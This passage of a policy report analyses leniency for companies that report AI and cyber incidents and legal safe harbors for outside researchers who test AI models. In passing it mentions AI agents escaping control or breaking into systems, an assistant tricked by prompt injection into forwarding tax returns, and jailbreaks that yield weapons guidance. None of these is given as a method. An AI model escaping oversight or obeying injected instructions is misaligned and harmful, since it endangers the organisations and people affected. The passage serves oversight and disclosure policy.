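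A discount for reporting can also be so large that it discourages prevention. Suppose a $60,000 precaution would prevent an incident, and the fine is the only consequence of the incident that the company cares about. If the company expects a $100,000 fine, it buys the precaution. If the regulator cuts the fine to $50,000 for companies that report, the company saves $10,000 by skipping the precaution and reporting the incident.

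AI and cybersecurity incidents complicate the rule in two ways. First, reporting costs a company much more than the fine. In the refund example, silence was $1.4 million cheaper than reporting before any fine, so even waiving a $1 million fine entirely would not make reporting the cheaper choice. If the fine were $20 million, the expected fine for silence would be $2 million, and the company would report if the regulator fined it less than $600,000 for coming forward. That is a discount of more than 97%, but the company would still bear the other costs of reporting.

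Second, a company has to find an incident before it can report it. If a reported incident costs the company $99,000 and an unreported one costs $100,000 on average, finding and reporting an incident saves only $1,000. If monitoring costs $30,000 for each incident it finds, the fine for a reported incident has to be below $70,000 to make monitoring worthwhile, unless the law separately requires it.

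### The US Treasury and ransom payments

American sanctions law prohibits payments to certain criminals and foreign groups, even when the payer had no way of knowing who they were. A ransomware victim that pays may therefore break the law by accident, which gives it another reason to hide the attack. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces the sanctions, tried to weaken this incentive with its *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021).

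OFAC promised to treat a report of an attack as a voluntary self-disclosure and a significant mitigating factor if the report was complete and the company sent it, on its own initiative, to law enforcement or another relevant agency as soon as possible after discovering the attack. Steptoe's *OFAC Issues Revised Ransomware Advisory* points out that OFAC does not usually count a report to another agency as self-disclosure. Under this policy, a hospital that calls the FBI the morning it discovers an attack can qualify before anyone knows whether the attackers are under sanctions.

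Companies earn further credit if they keep cooperating, for example by handing over technical details and the payment instructions. They also earn credit for security measures taken beforehand, such as offline backups. OFAC added that it would be more likely to close such cases with a private letter instead of a public penalty.

The private letter may be a stronger incentive than the reduced fine because it avoids both the fine and the publicity. Under OFAC's general enforcement guidelines, self-disclosure halves the base penalty in the most serious cases. For a $4 million ransom, the base penalty would normally fall from the maximum of $8 million, twice the payment, to $4 million. By Kaplow and Shavell's rule, that reduction is enough to make a company come forward only if it thinks it has at least an even chance of getting caught.

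The advisory does not have the force of law, and OFAC did not define "as soon as possible." It also covers only the sanctions violation, so a victim's customers can still sue over the poor security that let the attackers in.

### Medical devices and the 60-day repair

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used leniency to encourage repairs. Manufacturers normally have to report to the FDA when they correct a device to reduce a risk to health. In FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the agency said it did not intend to enforce this duty for a security flaw that posed an unacceptable risk to patients, provided that four conditions were met:

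- Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event associated with the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning about it, the manufacturer tells its customers, identifies temporary protections and draws up a repair plan.
- Within 60 days, it fixes the flaw, checks that the fix works and distributes it.
- It actively participates in an organization through which companies share information about such flaws, and gives that organization its notices to customers.

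A manufacturer that learned of a flaw on March 1 would have until March 31 to warn customers and until April 30 to distribute the fix. The FDA had first proposed a tighter schedule, giving manufacturers 30 days to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to National Law Review's *FDA Issues New Draft Guidance on Postmarket Cybersecurity for Medical Devices* (2016). A rushed change to a pacemaker can also be dangerous, and the final guidance warns against protections that introduce more risk than the flaw itself.

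The FDA waived a report to itself if the manufacturer warned the device's users and other manufacturers. In one of its examples, a stranger could reprogram an implanted device because its password is fixed. The manufacturer distributes a patch within 60 days but still has to report the problem because it does not belong to an information-sharing organization. The FDA also kept the separate duty to report deaths and serious injuries, and makers of the highest-risk devices still have to describe their repairs in annual reports.

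Congress later made some of this behavior mandatory. A law passed in December 2022 requires companies that have applied for approval of an internet-capable device since March 29, 2023 to submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. They must also supply patches, as soon as possible for critical flaws. Failing to meet these security requirements is itself a violation. The law did not adopt the 30-day and 60-day limits or end the FDA's offer.

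AI developers could not always meet a 60-day repair deadline, because many AI flaws have no patch. But the FDA accepts a lasting workaround if it reduces the risk enough. The accounting firm whose assistant forwarded tax returns could meet a similar standard by requiring an employee to approve every file the assistant sends, even if the model remained just as easy to trick.

### What one British company got for reporting

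Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), made a vaguer promise in September 2023. In its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the ICO agreed to publicize that it "looks favourably" on organizations that suffer an attack of national importance, tell the NCSC about it and cooperate. It also said it would consider whether it could be more specific about how this affects fines. The agreement is not legally binding. The ICO signed an almost identical one with the National Crime Agency a year later, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

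A case from March 2025 shows how much such a report can be worth. Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, had suffered a ransomware attack in August 2022 that affected the data of 79,404 people. The ICO (2025) set out its calculation in the penalty notice:

| Step | Fine |
|---|---|
| Legal maximum | £8,700,000 |
| 65% for seriousness, then 80% for the size of the company | £4,524,000 |
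| 15% off for limiting the harm and reporting to the NCSC and the National Crime Agency | £3,845,400 |
| 20% off for settling without an appeal | £3,076,320 |

The ICO provisionally proposed fining Advanced £6.09 million, then reduced the fine to about £3 million. The ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025) lists the company's engagement with the authorities as one of several reasons for the reduction. It seems to have been a fairly minor one. The 15% discount that covered this engagement was worth £678,600, less than a quarter of the total reduction, and part of it was for limiting the harm. Advanced saved more, £769,080, by agreeing not to appeal.

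A 15% discount would persuade a company to report only if it already thought detection was very likely. The discount also can't have influenced Advanced, which reported shortly after discovering the attack, more than a year before the ICO made its promise. Future victims can learn from the case that reporting brings some credit, but not how much.

### China's mandate with leniency built in

China's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*, in force since November 1, 2025, combine leniency with mandatory reporting. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents within one hour, and most other companies within four. The internet regulator may reduce or waive the liability of a company that had taken reasonable and necessary precautions, reported as required, followed its emergency plan and limited the damage. A company that reports late, leaves things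 out, lies or hides an incident faces heavier punishment if serious harm follows.

The measures therefore reduce penalties for companies that report and increase them for companies that stay silent. The leniency also extends to the individuals responsible, who may care more about their own punishment than about the company's. The measures could apply to some control incidents as well as attacks, since they define an incident to include harm from software defects and malfunctions. But the regulator decides case by case whether to be lenient, so a company with four hours to report has little time to work out whether it can expect leniency.

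### Whether leniency brings reports and repairs

No published study has tested whether any of these four policies led companies to report more cyberattacks or fix flaws sooner. The American policy would be especially hard to evaluate because its most lenient outcome is a private letter.

The best evidence comes from pollution regulation. Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through a systematic check, disclose it within 21 days and generally correct it within 60. A company that discovers the violation another way can get 75% off that part of the fine. The EPA excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, and it can still collect any money the company saved by breaking the law.

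In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement action, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This is roughly what Kaplow and Shavell's rule predicts, because a recent inspection makes detection seem more likely and immunity reduces the legal risk of reporting.

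A second study by the same researchers, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these facilities, which the improvement seems to justify. But the companies chose whether to disclose, so those already trying to improve may have been the most willing to come forward.

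In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), however, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies had disclosed under the policy with those the EPA had found itself, and concluded that the disclosed ones were typically minor. Many concerned paperwork rather than pollution. Leniency for AI incidents could likewise lead developers to report many harmless test failures while keeping quiet about serious escapes.

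Leniency has uncovered serious misconduct in at least one field. In 1993, the US Justice Department expanded its offer of amnesty for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. But each cartel member has to worry that another will confess first. A developer whose agent has escaped often has no reason to fear being reported first, unless a victim, a hosting company or an outside evaluator also has the evidence.

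### Safe harbors for AI developers

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. Its brief also calls for rules on what data developers must preserve, independent investigations of the most serious incidents, and repair plans with follow-up checks. These measures would help a safe harbor work, because an authority can't judge whether a report deserves leniency unless it has evidence to check the report against.

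A pilot would also let an authority collect the missing evidence. For two years, say, the authority could record how long developers took to report each incident and whether anyone else was likely to have found it. If most reports concerned trivial failures or incidents already in the news, the authority would know that the discount was achieving little.

American regulators can't currently reduce penalties by much, because California's fines are already low and few control incidents meet the state's reporting threshold. Developers have more to fear from lawsuits like the one California's attorney general filed over Hugging Face. An attorney general could promise leniency in cases their own office brings, but only legislation could bind other states or private plaintiffs.

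The European Commission can impose much larger fines, so it can offer larger reductions. When it sets a fine, it must consider commitments made under the code of practice. It could publish the discount it would give for a prompt report. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which would lose $20 million by reporting an escaped agent, expected a $60 million fine if it were caught hiding the escape. With a 50% chance of being caught, it would report if the fine after reporting were below $10 million, a discount of more than 83%. With a 25% chance, even a complete waiver would not be enough unless being caught also brought other losses.

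In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed liability safe harbors modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from such protection. Their safe harbor would cover liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". That might only protect a developer from claims that it should not have shared the information, or it might also reduce its liability for the incident. Only the broader protection, which the EPA's policy provides, would count as leniency.

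They would pair the safe harbor with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which approved auditors could help detect. They share the concern that a duty to disclose test results could deter rigorous testing. That risk is a good reason for regulators to be especially lenient about failures that a developer finds through its own tests.

For a voluntary system, Kolt and colleagues suggest something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages for participating in good faith. If a developer deposited $50 million and risked losing all of it for hiding an incident, a 10% chance of exposure would add $5 million to the expected cost of hiding it. At the same odds, California's maximum fine of $1 million would add $100,000. The bond's effect would weaken as the developer got its money back, and developers would first have to agree to pay.

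### Conditions that a developer could meet

Each condition on leniency excludes some companies that don't deserve it, but also makes leniency less certain for those that do. Suppose the fine is $1 million, the chance of detection is 10%, and companies that qualify for leniency pay $100,000. A developer that thinks it has a 60% chance of qualifying expects to pay 0.6 × $100,000 + 0.4 × $1 million = $460,000 if it reports, but only $100,000 if it stays silent. Regulators should therefore set few conditions, and developers should be able to check whether they meet them before reporting.

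The first condition is prompt reporting. A developer could send a short notice within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had occurred, and correct it later without penalty. It should also have to come forward before anyone traces the incident to it. Otherwise, it could wait until exposure looked likely and then claim the lighter penalty. But requiring it to report before the incident became public would be too strict. Hugging Face announced the July break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible, so OpenAI's admission five days later still gave the authorities important information. OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal would have come too late to qualify.

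The report should also be complete, though the developer could file it first and would then have to add what it learned later. Leniency would cover only the conduct it disclosed. If Anthropic had reported one of its model's visa applications while knowingly leaving out the other 19, it would have received no leniency for those 19. From the moment it discovers the incident, the developer should have to preserve the agents' logs, the relevant permissions and any monitoring alerts, so that such omissions are detectable.

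The FDA's two deadlines are a reasonable model for repairs. Within 30 days, the developer would put temporary limits on the system and warn anyone affected whom it had not already told. Within 60 days, it would fix the cause or adopt a lasting restriction, such as cutting off the agents' internet access. A hacked company needs to be warned much sooner than day 30, so the duty to notify victims should have a separate, shorter deadline.

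The condition that rules out reckless conduct is the hardest to write, because almost any incident looks foreseeable afterward and a developer that feared being called reckless would stay silent. The law could instead list a few disqualifying acts, such as ignoring an earlier warning about the same weakness, knowingly running agents with monitoring switched off, or restarting them before fixing the cause of an escape. The Hugging Face break-in would be a difficult case because OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards to measure its models' hacking ability, which can be legitimate. The decision would depend on how carefully OpenAI had isolated the test.

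An authority can reduce the remaining uncertainty before a developer commits to reporting an incident. The Justice Department lets a company that suspects it took part in a cartel reserve its place in line for leniency while it investigates. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer's lawyer describe an incident without naming the client and ask whether it would qualify for a lighter penalty.

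### The objection that leniency excuses carelessness

Critics can fairly object that a company should not escape punishment for poor security just because it reported an incident. Waiving the entire penalty for every company that reports would make carelessness cheaper. Under a discount set by Kaplow and Shavell's rule, however, the average careless company would pay about as much as before. Leniency also need not affect compensation. If an agent destroyed a hospital's records, the developer could pay a smaller fine to the state and still owe the hospital for all of the damage.

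The objection is stronger when a regulator misjudges the chance of detection. If it sets the discount for a 10% chance and the real chance is 50%, a company that reports pays $100,000 instead of an expected $500,000. Regulators can't observe the incidents they miss, so they will sometimes make this mistake. A regulator that is unsure can keep a substantial fine for companies that report and raise the fine for concealment instead. If silent companies face a $2 million fine, a $100,000 fine for those that report is less than the expected fine for staying silent at any chance of detection above 5%, before counting the other costs of reporting.

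Leniency is also hard to defend politically. The public sees a company that let its agent break into a hospital pay a tenth of the usual fine, but can't see which companies would have said nothing without leniency. An official who had promised Anthropic leniency for reporting the visa applications would have had to defend it within a day, when the White House made its public demand.

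## Legal protection for outside researchers who find flaws

Leniency attracts reports only if companies think that someone else, such as an outside researcher, might expose them. In the refund example, the company had a 10% chance of exposure and would have reported if that chance had been above about 22%. If outside researchers also had a 13% chance of finding and publishing the attackers' trick, the combined chance of exposure would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.87, or about 22%, just enough to make reporting the cheaper choice.

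In practice the effect is less direct, because researchers mostly find vulnerabilities, not incidents. Someone who discovers that an assistant will approve false refunds doesn't know whether thieves have already used the flaw. But if the researcher published it, the company's clients would check their own refunds and could find any thefts. This only works if the researcher is free to publish. If the company buys the finding under a contract that forbids disclosure, it learns about the flaw with little added risk that an incident will be exposed.

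If an unpaid researcher sees a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $200,000, reporting a flaw has an expected cost of $2,000, which would deter many people from this work. Some outside discoveries carry almost no legal risk. For example, the four researchers who reconstructed the wiki incident read a public edit history. Testing a company's model is riskier because it means using the company's computers, often against its rules.

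### What a researcher risks by testing a model

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access they have. Some prosecutors and companies used to argue that breaking a website's terms of service was enough to violate it. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in a 2021 case about a police officer who took money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) explains that, under this decision, a person who has access to data does not violate the CFAA merely by looking at it for an improper purpose.

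A researcher who opens an ordinary chatbot account and types prompts designed to defeat the chatbot's safety rules is in a fairly strong position under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The company gave the researcher access, and the researcher gets back only what the model writes. The position is weaker if a prompt makes the model output another customer's files, which the account never covered, or if the company has banned the researcher. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban might face the same claim.

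Copyright law is a smaller threat to this kind of testing. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a program. It could apply to someone who breaks the encryption on a device to study the AI model inside, but probably not to someone who jailbreaks a model by typing prompts, since that changes what the model writes without unlocking a protected work.

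The most likely penalty for an outside researcher is an account ban. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies. A developer can close an account without going to court, and a researcher who is banned partway through studying a model can't buy access to the same model from a competitor.

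### How US officials reduced the risk for ordinary software

In May 2022, the Department of Justice for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to make the type of device or service tested, or its users, safer.

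The department also ruled out charges for merely breaking terms of service, for example by embellishing a dating profile. It warned that searching for flaws to extort the owner is not good faith, even if the person calls it research. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before charging anyone under the CFAA. If the specialists advise against charges, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General before filing them.

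A private company can still sue under the CFAA if it has suffered a loss, usually of at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating an intrusion counts toward that sum. Hiring outside experts to examine a suspicious account could cost that much in a day or two. Seyfarth Shaw's *DOJ Announces It Will Not Charge CFAA Violations for Good-Faith Security Research* notes that recent court decisions seem to have narrowed civil liability too, but a researcher may have to pay a lawyer to show that they aren't liable.

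States also have their own computer-crime laws. In October 2021, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* found that a Missouri government website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in its page code. The newspaper warned the state and held the story until officials had fixed the problem. Governor Mike Parson still called for a prosecution, and a county prosecutor declined to bring charges about four months later. The federal policy, issued later in 2022, would not have bound that prosecutor.

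Copyright exemptions offer firmer protection. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities from Section 1201, after the Copyright Office makes a recommendation. A general exemption for security research dates from 2015, though narrower ones had already covered security testing of copy-protected compact discs and video games. Because an exemption lifts the prohibition, it also blocks private suits over bypassing access controls. But it lasts only three years, so researchers must keep requesting renewals.

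The government also opened its own systems to outside testing. In September 2020, CISA (2020) ordered civilian federal agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies for their internet-accessible systems. CISA's *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020) explains that these policies state where to send a report, which tests people may run on which systems, and what response to expect. Agencies also had to promise not to pursue legal action against people who made a good-faith effort to follow the policy.

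By the end of 2022, 40 agency programs had joined a reporting platform that CISA set up for this purpose. They had received 4,091 submissions, according to SC Magazine's *Public researchers tipped feds to 1300 valid vulnerabilities last year*. Of these, 1,330 were valid, including 192 that described critical flaws. Agencies had fixed 1,119 of the flaws, taking 38 days on average. In 2023, researchers reported another 1,094 valid flaws, 82% more than in 2022, according to Bugcrowd's *CISA’s VDP platform annual report explained*.

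Outsiders clearly will report flaws to organizations that invite them to. The effect of the legal promise is harder to isolate, because the directive also gave researchers an address for reports and required agencies to handle them. Agencies on the platform received an average of 155 more reports than other agencies, but those on the platform may also have had more systems to test. Bugcrowd helps run the platform, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the program's success.

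### The 2024 copyright decision on AI research

In the most recent round of copyright exemptions, researchers asked for one for AI "trustworthiness" research, which included testing whether generative models produce biased or sexually explicit content. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported allowing the research. The Copyright Office recommended against an exemption, and the Library of Congress followed its advice in October 2024, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024).

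The Copyright Office's refusal to exempt AI security research from Section 1201 was a smaller setback for researchers than it sounds. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office says the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". If Section 1201 doesn't prohibit a test, the tester doesn't need an exemption. Even with an exemption, a developer could still have closed a researcher's account.

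But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that, even after the decision, Section 1201 probably still prohibits people from breaking encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security. A researcher could legally break a hiring program's encryption to see whether attackers can steal applicants' data, but might not be allowed to break it to see whether the program discriminates against women.

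The Justice Department's charging policy similarly protects only work on a "security flaw or vulnerability". A prompt injection that steals files is plainly a security flaw. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a bomb may be one, while a tendency to invent legal citations probably isn't. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the Copyright Office and the Justice Department have confirmed the gap in protection for AI research.

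Petitions for the next round of exemptions were due on August 24, 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office says renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. An AI exemption that nobody requested by the deadline will probably have to wait for the following round.

### Safe harbors and shared reporting for AI

In 2024, Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and his co-authors proposed that AI developers offer two kinds of safe harbor. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Because developers may be reluctant to protect people who criticize them, they also proposed letting independent institutions such as universities vet researchers in advance, or giving researchers an independent way to appeal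 a ban.

Even a researcher who feels legally safe may not know where to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form from MITRE's AI security program had 53. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. A researcher whose jailbreak worked on several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each company, since developers seldom seem to share reports with competitors.

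FLARE-AI is a free, open-source tool that produces a single report for developers, agencies and databases. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine what the researcher sees next. Six fields are compulsory, and the researcher can fill in up to 30. The tool then creates a report that people and computers can read. The researcher can download it anonymously or choose recipients from a list of dozens.

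FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers looking for unfixed flaws. Suppose a researcher finds that a string of text makes four companies' chatbots reveal their hidden instructions. The researcher could use the tool to write one report and send it to all four. A company that might otherwise have ignored the report would know that three competitors, and perhaps a coordinator such as CERT/CC, had a copy.

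Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found. They noticed ambiguous terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, and the developers fixed both problems. These sessions tested whether people could use the form. It is still unknown whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues list both questions as future work. FLARE-AI also gives researchers no legal protection, and its creators say safe harbors remain essential.

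### What disclosure programs ask of researchers

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *From bugs to bypasses*, which covers ways around the safeguards that keep AI models from producing harmful output. The two bodies advised AI developers to define clearly what they want people to find, address known weaknesses before launching a disclosure program, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

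The two bodies also warned that a program can be expensive to run and does not by itself make a model safer. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* reports that they advised developers to establish mature security management first, because otherwise developers may mishandle the reports. The two bodies left some questions open, such as how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model will be used, since the same jailbreak might be harmless in a game but dangerous in a laboratory assistant.

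They also asked how open such programs should be. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes their view that open programs bring more varied submissions, while invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage. They suggested combining the two by letting anyone take part and giving trusted testers extra access.

Invitation-only programs often require researchers to keep their findings confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that make their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants must first sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. A developer has good reason to keep a working prompt for weapons instructions secret, but less reason to stop a researcher from telling a government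 that the prompt existed or warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic runs a more open program for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. The program doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of government pressure after the model's launch, not because cyberattacks are more dangerous than weapons. Researchers in the open program can put pressure on Anthropic to fix a flaw, which those in the closed program mostly can't do.

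Researchers outside these programs may get no answer. Piao and colleagues found that most vendors that mention jailbreaks in their disclosure policies refuse reports of them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's experience, but a safe harbor would not have improved it, because legal protection for sending reports doesn't oblige anyone to read them.

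### A company's promise, a model policy and a statute

A company's promise not to sue has more legal force than most voluntary commitments. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access without authorization, so a company that authorizes a test in advance gives the researcher a strong defense, even against a prosecutor. But a company can authorize tests only on its own systems. If a researcher tests an accounting firm's assistant that runs on a developer's model, the developer's promise may cover the model, but it doesn't cover the firm's mailbox.

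The guide that CISA and its partners published in July 2026 includes sample wording for such a promise. The supplier states that it considers research under its policy authorized, "will not recommend or pursue legal action", and will make the authorization known if someone else sues the researcher. CISA and its partners also advise companies to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements, to consider accepting anonymous reports, and to acknowledge reports within a set time, such as two or three business days.

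Some of the guide's advice would need changes for AI. It lists copying data and repeatedly accessing a system among the activities a company might prohibit. To show that a model leaks private training data, a researcher has to obtain some of that data. Researchers also need to repeat requests, because a model may refuse the same one 97 times and comply three times. A policy for AI could instead limit the number of queries and require researchers to delete any personal data once the developer has confirmed the flaw.

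Companies are free to ignore the guide. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the research-protection project disclose.io, welcomed the guide but noted that it does not change the CFAA or Britain's Computer Misuse Act. The British government has promised researchers a statutory defense. In July 2026, it told the House of Lords that the defense belonged in a national security bill it had not yet published.

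Belgium has had a statutory safe harbor since February 2023. Researchers there commit no crime by looking for flaws in a system without the owner's permission, provided they don't intend harm, do no more than necessary to confirm the flaw, and promptly tell both the owner and the national cybersecurity agency. They also need the agency's agreement before they publish, so the owner can't veto publication and the researcher can't threaten the owner with it.

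| Protection | Whom it binds | What the researcher still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Company's promise | The company, for tests that follow its policy | Suits by other companies whose systems the test reaches, and an account ban unless the policy rules it out |
| Regulator's model policy | Nobody until a company adopts it | Everything until then, and afterward the same as under a company's promise |
| Federal charging policy | Federal prosecutors | Private suits, state charges, account bans and a change of policy |
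| Statutory safe harbor | Prosecutors and courts, and private parties if the statute covers their claims | Charges for breaking the statute's conditions, foreign law, and account bans unless the statute forbids them |

A legislature could combine these approaches by requiring large AI developers to publish a disclosure policy with a safe harbor, much as CISA required of federal agencies. The law would have to specify what the policy covers, because otherwise a developer could comply by promising not to sue people who report flaws in its website while still banning those who test its models.

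### Bad-faith testers, weak reports and the meaning of good faith

A researcher testing whether a model will help build a chemical weapon sends the same prompts as someone who wants to build one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. If a developer promised never to ban anyone who claimed to be doing research, attackers would make the same claim.

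For the most dangerous subjects, a developer could therefore limit account protection to researchers whose identity it or an independent body had checked. Anonymous researchers could still send reports but would risk losing their accounts. A promise not to sue is harder to abuse than a promise not to close accounts, because the developer can still close a suspicious account and decide about legal action later, when it knows whether the person reported the flaw or used it.

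Weak reports are a more common problem than malicious ones. Only about a third of the submissions to the federal platform by the end of 2022 were valid. AI has made reports much easier to produce, and the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for them in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-written submissions. Even good reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. By July 2026, an Anthropic program had used AI to find 6,202 possible serious flaws in open-source software, and about 91% of those that people had checked were real. According to *Policy Pulse*, some of the volunteers who maintain the software asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

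A safe harbor can protect a researcher without requiring the company to pay for a report or investigate it in full, so it need not make this worse. Developers can also ask for evidence that makes a report quicker to check. For a jailbreak, that would include the prompt, the exact model version, whether the researcher used the model through a website or another company's product, and how often the prompt worked. A report that a prompt succeeded in 40 of 50 attempts is much more useful than a screenshot of one success.

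Good faith is difficult to define because it partly depends on motive. The Justice Department requires researchers to access a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, but many researchers also hope for a bounty, a publication or new clients. Prosecutors can probably tell these motives from extortion, but researchers worried about prosecution would still prefer conditions based on conduct, such as stopping once they have confirmed the flaw, telling the developer within a week and demanding nothing in return for silence. The hardest condition to settle is how long researchers must wait before publishing a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed.

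Some tests are illegal even when the researcher acts in good faith and has the developer's permission. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, the researcher may commit a crime merely by keeping the evidence. FLARE-AI therefore directs such reports to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting them. Only a legislature can make this kind of testing lawful. In November 2025, the British government proposed allowing authorized testers, including AI developers and child-protection organizations, to check whether models can generate such images. Authorizing testers in advance avoids disputes over whether they acted in good faith, but anyone else who runs these tests could still be prosecuted.

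## What reporting rules can cost

A reporting rule can bring in many reports and still leave people less safe. If a company reports an unfixed flaw to an authority, a spy or thief who gets hold of the report can use it to attack. Reporting also takes up the time of engineers who should be fixing the problem and officials who have to read the reports. Lawmakers can reduce most of these problems, but usually have to accept slower or less detailed reports.

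### Reports about flaws that nobody has fixed

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They file reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under the timetable in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and an initial assessment within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The Act would normally cover an AI assistant that customers install, but generally not a model that people use only through a website.

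The report goes first to a national incident-response team, usually in the country where the company makes its security decisions. That team passes it to its counterparts in every other member state where the product is available, and ENISA normally gets a copy immediately. Up to 27 national teams and ENISA could therefore learn of a flaw in a popular product before a patch exists.

Critics objected to this while the Act was still a proposal. EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023), an open letter from civil society groups, warned that dozens of agencies could hold real-time databases of unfixed flaws. In October, security experts objected in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). They feared that governments would use the flaws for spying, that hackers would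 steal information about them, and that vendors would become less willing to hear from researchers if each disclosure triggered many government notices. They argued that leaving out the technical details would not solve this, because a skilled attacker who knows that a flaw exists can reconstruct it. One signatory was Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who otherwise saw the Act as a step forward, according to Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity experts raise concerns over vulnerability disclosure requirements*.

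The experts wanted lawmakers to ban intelligence and offensive uses of the reports, exempt good-faith research, and let companies wait until a fix was public. A supporter quoted in Vigilance Security Magazine's *EU's new vulnerability disclosure rules receives mixed reactions from security experts* replied that the rules would help organizations stop flaws from spreading and respond better to attacks. I think a better reply is that the Act covers flaws somebody is already using to attack people, so secrecy has partly failed before the company files anything.

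The final Act also addressed some of the critics' concerns. The duty applies only to malicious exploitation, so a researcher's test doesn't trigger it. In exceptional circumstances, such as when sharing a report would create an imminent high risk, the national team can hold it back, and ENISA then sees only part of it. Article 16 (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) also lets the team delay sharing while a researcher and a vendor are coordinating disclosure. But companies can't wait for a patch before reporting, and the Act does not appear to ban offensive use.

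Outsiders may not learn for some time how well this works. ENISA's first report on trends is due within 24 months of the start of the duty, or by September 2028, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### What happened to flaws reported in China

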